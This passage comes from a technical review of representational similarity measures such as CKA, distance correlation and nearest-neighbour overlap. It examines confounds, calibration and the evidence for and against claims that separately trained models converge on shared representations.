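pdCor(X, Y; Z) = A*·B* / √((A*·A*) × (B*·B*))

Despite its name, it is on the same scale as debiased dCor squared and can be negative. If R stands for debiased dCor squared, the formula becomes

pdCor(X, Y; Z) = (R_XY − R_XZ R_YZ) / √((1 − R_XZ²)(1 − R_YZ²))

which has the same form as an ordinary partial correlation. Suppose the full and truncated representations each have an R of 0.8 with the word counts. If their R with each other is 0.9, the partial distance correlation is 0.72. If it is 0.7, the partial distance correlation is only 0.17. A score of 0.7 that looks respectable alone could thus come almost entirely from the words that both versions contain.

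Partial distance correlation doesn't need the step that removes negative eigenvalues. Székely and Rizzo proved that every table produced by its subtraction is the centred distance table of some set of n points. Adding a constant to every distance between different points doesn't change the table under debiased centring, but it does under ordinary double centring.

According to *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues, 2024), Zhen and colleagues used the method in deep learning in 2022 to remove what several models have in common and examine what is unique to each. Adhane and colleagues applied the idea to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher". They took the student's table, subtracted the table of a similar network trained without a teacher, and used the remainder to highlight the parts of an image that mattered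 only to the student.

A similar subtraction could show what kind of structure truncation loses. Removing the truncated documents' table from the full documents' table leaves the part of the full geometry that truncation didn't preserve. A researcher could then compare the remainder with a table of known differences, such as whether two documents have the same topic.

Both adjustments remove only the part of a table that is proportional to the control table. If a network's distances depend on the words in a more complicated way, some of the words' influence remains. The significance test for partial distance correlation also failed in simulations by Kontemeniotis and colleagues, so the value is safer to use as a description than as a test. The adjustments can also remove too much. A good representation of a document should reflect its topic, but adjusting for a control table that captures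 the topic removes that information along with the superficial overlap. Vance and Flynn rejected deconfounded CKA for their purpose because they wanted a measure that responds to differences between datasets.

Rewording the inputs controls for shared words without a statistical adjustment. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that express the same abstract rule in two vocabularies with no tokens in common, so repeated words can't explain a high CKA at the last token. With documents, one could compare the full text with a paraphrase or translation of the truncated version, which would keep the topic but change the exact words.

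### Relevant and irrelevant text

Two cuts of the same length can have opposite effects on a model's answers. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened long test prompts to a quarter of their length in two ways, either by removing the middle or by removing only text that was irrelevant to the question. The study measured outputs and not activations. On BABILong, which hides a few relevant sentences in passages from books, the results for 240 prompts were:

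| Model | Change in score, middle removed | Change in score, irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.138 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.613 | +0.017 |

Removing the middle left all the relevant sentences in place in fewer than 1% of prompts. Similarly, on a second benchmark, where models answer questions about networks of connected points, all four models did significantly worse with the middle removed, but none did with only irrelevant text removed. On a third benchmark, however, where models have to give an earlier reply from a long conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.112 even when Arjmandi removed only irrelevant turns.

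CKA and dCor do not weight text by its relevance to an answer. Removing many pages of irrelevant prose could change the geometry of the representations considerably and improve the answers, while removing one crucial sentence might barely affect the similarity score. An experiment could test this by removing equal amounts of relevant and irrelevant text from the same documents and recording both the activations and the answers. If the similarity scores were equally low in both cases but only the removal of relevant text made the answers worse, the scores would reflect how much text was removed rather than its relevance.

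## Similar scores between different models

Some researchers use these scores to support the much broader claim that models trained separately, even on different kinds of data, come to represent the world in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from linear CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, and since 2024 several groups have disputed how much of the measured similarity is real.

### The convergence hypothesis

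*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective, data or modality (input type, such as images or text). It predicts that larger and more capable models will be more alike. One suggested reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models may also get closer to the best available representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

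Their theoretical argument concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. For an ideal learner of this kind, the inner product between the vectors for observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If images and captions both correspond one-to-one with the same underlying events, these probabilities are the same in both modalities. The two Gram matrices then differ only by a constant, which double centring removes, so linear CKA and dCor would both be 1. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit convergence.

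The measurements are far from this ideal. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, using k = 10 and taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16, which means that the models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or major differences.

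"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA and found only "a very weak trend", even within one modality. It switched to nearest-neighbour overlap partly on the grounds that it might not matter exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a reasonable choice, but the paper's theoretical argument predicts agreement on every distance, which neighbour overlap doesn't test.

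### What survives recalibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the permutation baseline described earlier to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. They searched again for the best pair of layers in every shuffle. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
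|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

(The 0.86 for plain CKA doesn't contradict the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a small rise can still be a consistent one.)

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

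The calibration itself may partly cause the loss of the CKA trend, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026). The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every layer, but the chance level of plain CKA rises with a layer's participation ratio. The highest shuffled score therefore tends to come from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that best matches the other model.

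For example, suppose the best-matching layer scores 0.30 in a small language model and 0.40 in a large one, with a chance level of 0.05 in both. Another layer has a chance level of 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one. Calibrating the maximum uses this other layer's higher chance level, which gives (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.22 for the small model and (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.14 for the large one, so the small model now scores higher. Calibrating each best-matching layer against its own chance level gives 0.26 for the small model and 0.37 for the large one, which keeps the original order.

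Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend in plain CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the plain score. When the comparison used a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last, calibration didn't change the sign of the CKA trend in any family, and it moved the trends in debiased CKA by no more than 0.06.

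This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted, so a mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation for that family. Preprocessing had an even larger effect. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA above chance was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations and scaled each vector to length 1, as Huh and colleagues had done, but −1.00 without the clipping. The trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92.

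Two models can also rank all distances in the same order but scale them differently. Shi and colleagues proved this for two idealised contrastive learners with different objectives. If the squared distance between two inputs is D for one learner, it approaches 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) for the other, where t is a constant. This curve flattens at large distances, much as an RBF kernel does, so CKA stays below 1 even though every input has the same neighbours in both models.

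This explanation doesn't fit pretrained vision and language models. Across 136 pairs, Shi and colleagues tried to predict one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with an increasing curve of any shape. The curve typically explained an additional 0.1% or so of the discrepancy, or less. The models rank the distances between inputs differently, so replacing CKA with dCor, which changes the exponent on the distances, is unlikely to reveal similarity that CKA missed.

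### Neighbours in larger datasets

Even the agreement on neighbours may be less local than it seems, because with 1,024 inputs the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10 and searched among up to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models within one modality still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was always 1% of the inputs, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the dataset grew.

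Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share only coarse structure, such as broad categories. Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as the dataset grows, and they attribute at least part of the fall in scores between modalities to this. Scores within each modality stay stable, which is the strongest evidence that the fine structure differs, because it shows that the measure doesn't fall for all models.

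Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continues in newer language models. The trend partly held when they measured ability by next-word prediction or common sense. When they used reasoning and knowledge benchmarks instead, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with vision models worse than the newer models' average did.

Their results on ImageNet photographs with long generated captions depended heavily on the measure. With linear CKA, scores between vision and language models were 83–92% of those between good vision models. With an RSA score based on the rank order of all distances, they were only 51–58%. Three principal components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. The RSA score was 0.75 with only those three components, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest back. A high CKA between an image model and a text model may therefore reflect agreement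 on a few broad distinctions.

### Whether similarity carries over to other datasets

A similarity score also applies only to the inputs used to compute it. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues tested whether two vision models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 models on each of 23 datasets, which gives 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets.

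The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the scores therefore stays fairly consistent, although their values can change considerably. The paper's conclusion that similarities "rarely transfer" is too strong for a correlation this high, unless the claim is about the values. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave the least consistent results.

The training objective affected how consistent similarities were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for supervised classifiers, particularly when these were compared with models trained on images and text together. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its similarity to other models depends more on whether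 a dataset contains those categories.

The evidence that the objective matters is observational, and a model's objective is closely tied to its training data. For example, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. The correlation also tends to be higher in groups whose scores vary widely. Image-text models are all quite similar to one another, so their scores vary less, whereas self-supervised models learn from very different tasks. Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety of tasks as a possible reason for their result.

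The hypothesis also implies that models that perform well should be similar to each other. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have high CKA. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Apparent convergence among accurate models can therefore depend on the choice of images.

### Shared representations and shared reasoning

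In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded activations at the last token of each problem. Most of the results come from 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at a "decision" point, the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that the models encode problems similarly but compute answers differently.

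The drop doesn't establish this. A probe can beat chance by detecting that a problem is hard, so the dividing layer may not be where the model's answer is determined. The last layers also help predict the next token, so two models could follow the same reasoning and still differ there because one begins its reply with "The" and the other with "To". The paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

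In the next test, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was 66% accurate, against 55% with shuffled labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the probe added only about three percentage points. It could have gained that much by detecting which benchmark a problem came from, if some benchmarks were harder than others for most models. The two models' features don't correspond, so the probe needs some mapping between them to transfer, and the result depends on that mapping.

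Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed, which is about one answer out of 70 even if they tested all 14 models. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

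That conclusion is plausible, but we can learn little from it about reasoning. A model doesn't need information about whether its answer will be right in order to find the answer, so removing that information should change few answers even if the models reason identically. A more relevant test would remove the directions that two models share and compare the effect with that of removing equally large random directions.

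They also found that the models were more alike on hard problems, with a CKA of 0.897, than on easy ones, with 0.830. The gap was 0.110 on the science benchmark, 0.084 on misconceptions, 0.007 on common sense and −0.122 on mathematics. These gaps average only 0.02, so much of the overall gap of 0.067 may come from the different mix of benchmarks among hard and easy problems.

Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a high score doesn't require any learning. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture. Comparing trained models with untrained ones, as Kornblith and colleagues did for image classifiers, would help show whether training had given the models something more in common.

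### Nearly identical outputs from different representations

Mathematics gives firmer support for separating representations from behaviour. In many of the cases where Braun and colleagues found the same function with a different geometry, the representations differ by an invertible linear map, which some researchers don't count as a real difference. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved a result that holds even if such differences are ignored, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025).

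They consider models that give label y for input x the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the representation of the input in the last layer, with M features, and g(y) is a vector for each label. Many classifiers and language models have this form, with the possible next tokens as labels. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their representations. This requires a *diversity condition*: the representations and the label vectors must each vary in all M dimensions.

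Nielsen and colleagues proved that the result does not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p / p′) weighted by the first model's probabilities p. If there are at least M + 1 labels, the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

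For example, suppose two classifiers each place cats, dogs, cars and lorries at four equally spaced points on a circle, with each label's vector pointing at its own class. Cats are opposite cars in one model and opposite dogs in the other. If f(x)·g(y) is 10 for the correct label, both models give that label a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. Lengthening the label vectors brings the divergence as close to zero as desired without moving any representation. With equally many inputs in each class, all at their class's point, linear CKA between the models is 0.5. Squared dCor is 0.84, because dCor gives relatively more weight to both models putting members of the same class together.

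The models disagree strongly about unlikely labels. For a picture of a cat, the log probability of "dog" is about −10 in one model and −20 in the other. KL divergence almost ignores this because both probabilities are tiny. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that compares log probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities. Its main term is the largest value, over the labels y, of

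√Varₓ[log p(y | x) / ψ(y; p) − log p′(y | x) / ψ(y; p′)]

where Varₓ is the variance over inputs and ψ(y; p) is the standard deviation over inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), for a fixed reference label y₀. Other terms make the same comparison across labels and compare the scaling factors. If the whole distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. The theorem requires the diversity condition and log probabilities that vary enough for the scaling factors not to be zero.

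With 4,096 features, 2M is 8,192, so this bound is informative only if ε is very small. It also guarantees similarity only up to a linear map, and such a map can still lower CKA and dCor.

The theorem shows that dissimilar models can exist, but not how common they are. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had quite different representations after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by the new distance and had more similar representations, which fits the idea that representations converge with scale. The construction also relies on nearly all the probability going to one label. If a language model spreads its probability over many plausible next words, its representations can't be rearranged as freely in this way.

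### Convergence obscured by noise and bias

Low scores don't necessarily refute the convergence hypothesis, since something shared could be present in every model and still be hard to measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, make this case with a model of how a network represents an input X:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes X has, and it is the same for every network. For the Golden Gate Bridge, these attributes might include being a tourist attraction and carrying traffic. M holds the weight a network gives each attribute (⊙ multiplies matching entries), A holds the direction it uses for each one, and η is noise from limited training data. If the noise and the overlap between attribute directions are small, inputs with many attributes in common are close together in every network. Longer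 distances can still differ between networks because they depend more on M and A.

Bangachev and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence:

- They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features were often more alike across models than the original activations.
- Subtracting the average vector and scaling every vector to length 1 consistently increased alignment.
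- Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, and the disagreement fell roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling noise would.

The evidence is suggestive, but each part has another possible explanation or a limited bearing on CKA. Linear CKA already centres the data, so subtracting the average can't raise it by itself, and any gain must come from the scaling. Common words also differ from rare ones in more than frequency. For example, tokenisers usually keep common words whole but split many rare words into pieces.

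Bangachev and colleagues also dispute that wider models have higher CKA only because of chance. A wider layer has room for attribute directions that overlap less, which would reduce bias and make models actually more alike. They found that the directions in their dictionaries overlapped less in wider models, but the original activation vectors did not. This is a plausible additional cause, but calibration is still needed. Shuffling the inputs keeps each model's attribute directions intact, so any remaining score can't come from similarities in how the models represent individual inputs.

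The model supports a weaker form of convergence than the one in the original hypothesis. Two networks could recognise exactly the same attributes and still have a linear CKA or dCor well below 1, because both scores also depend on the weight each network gives to those attributes.
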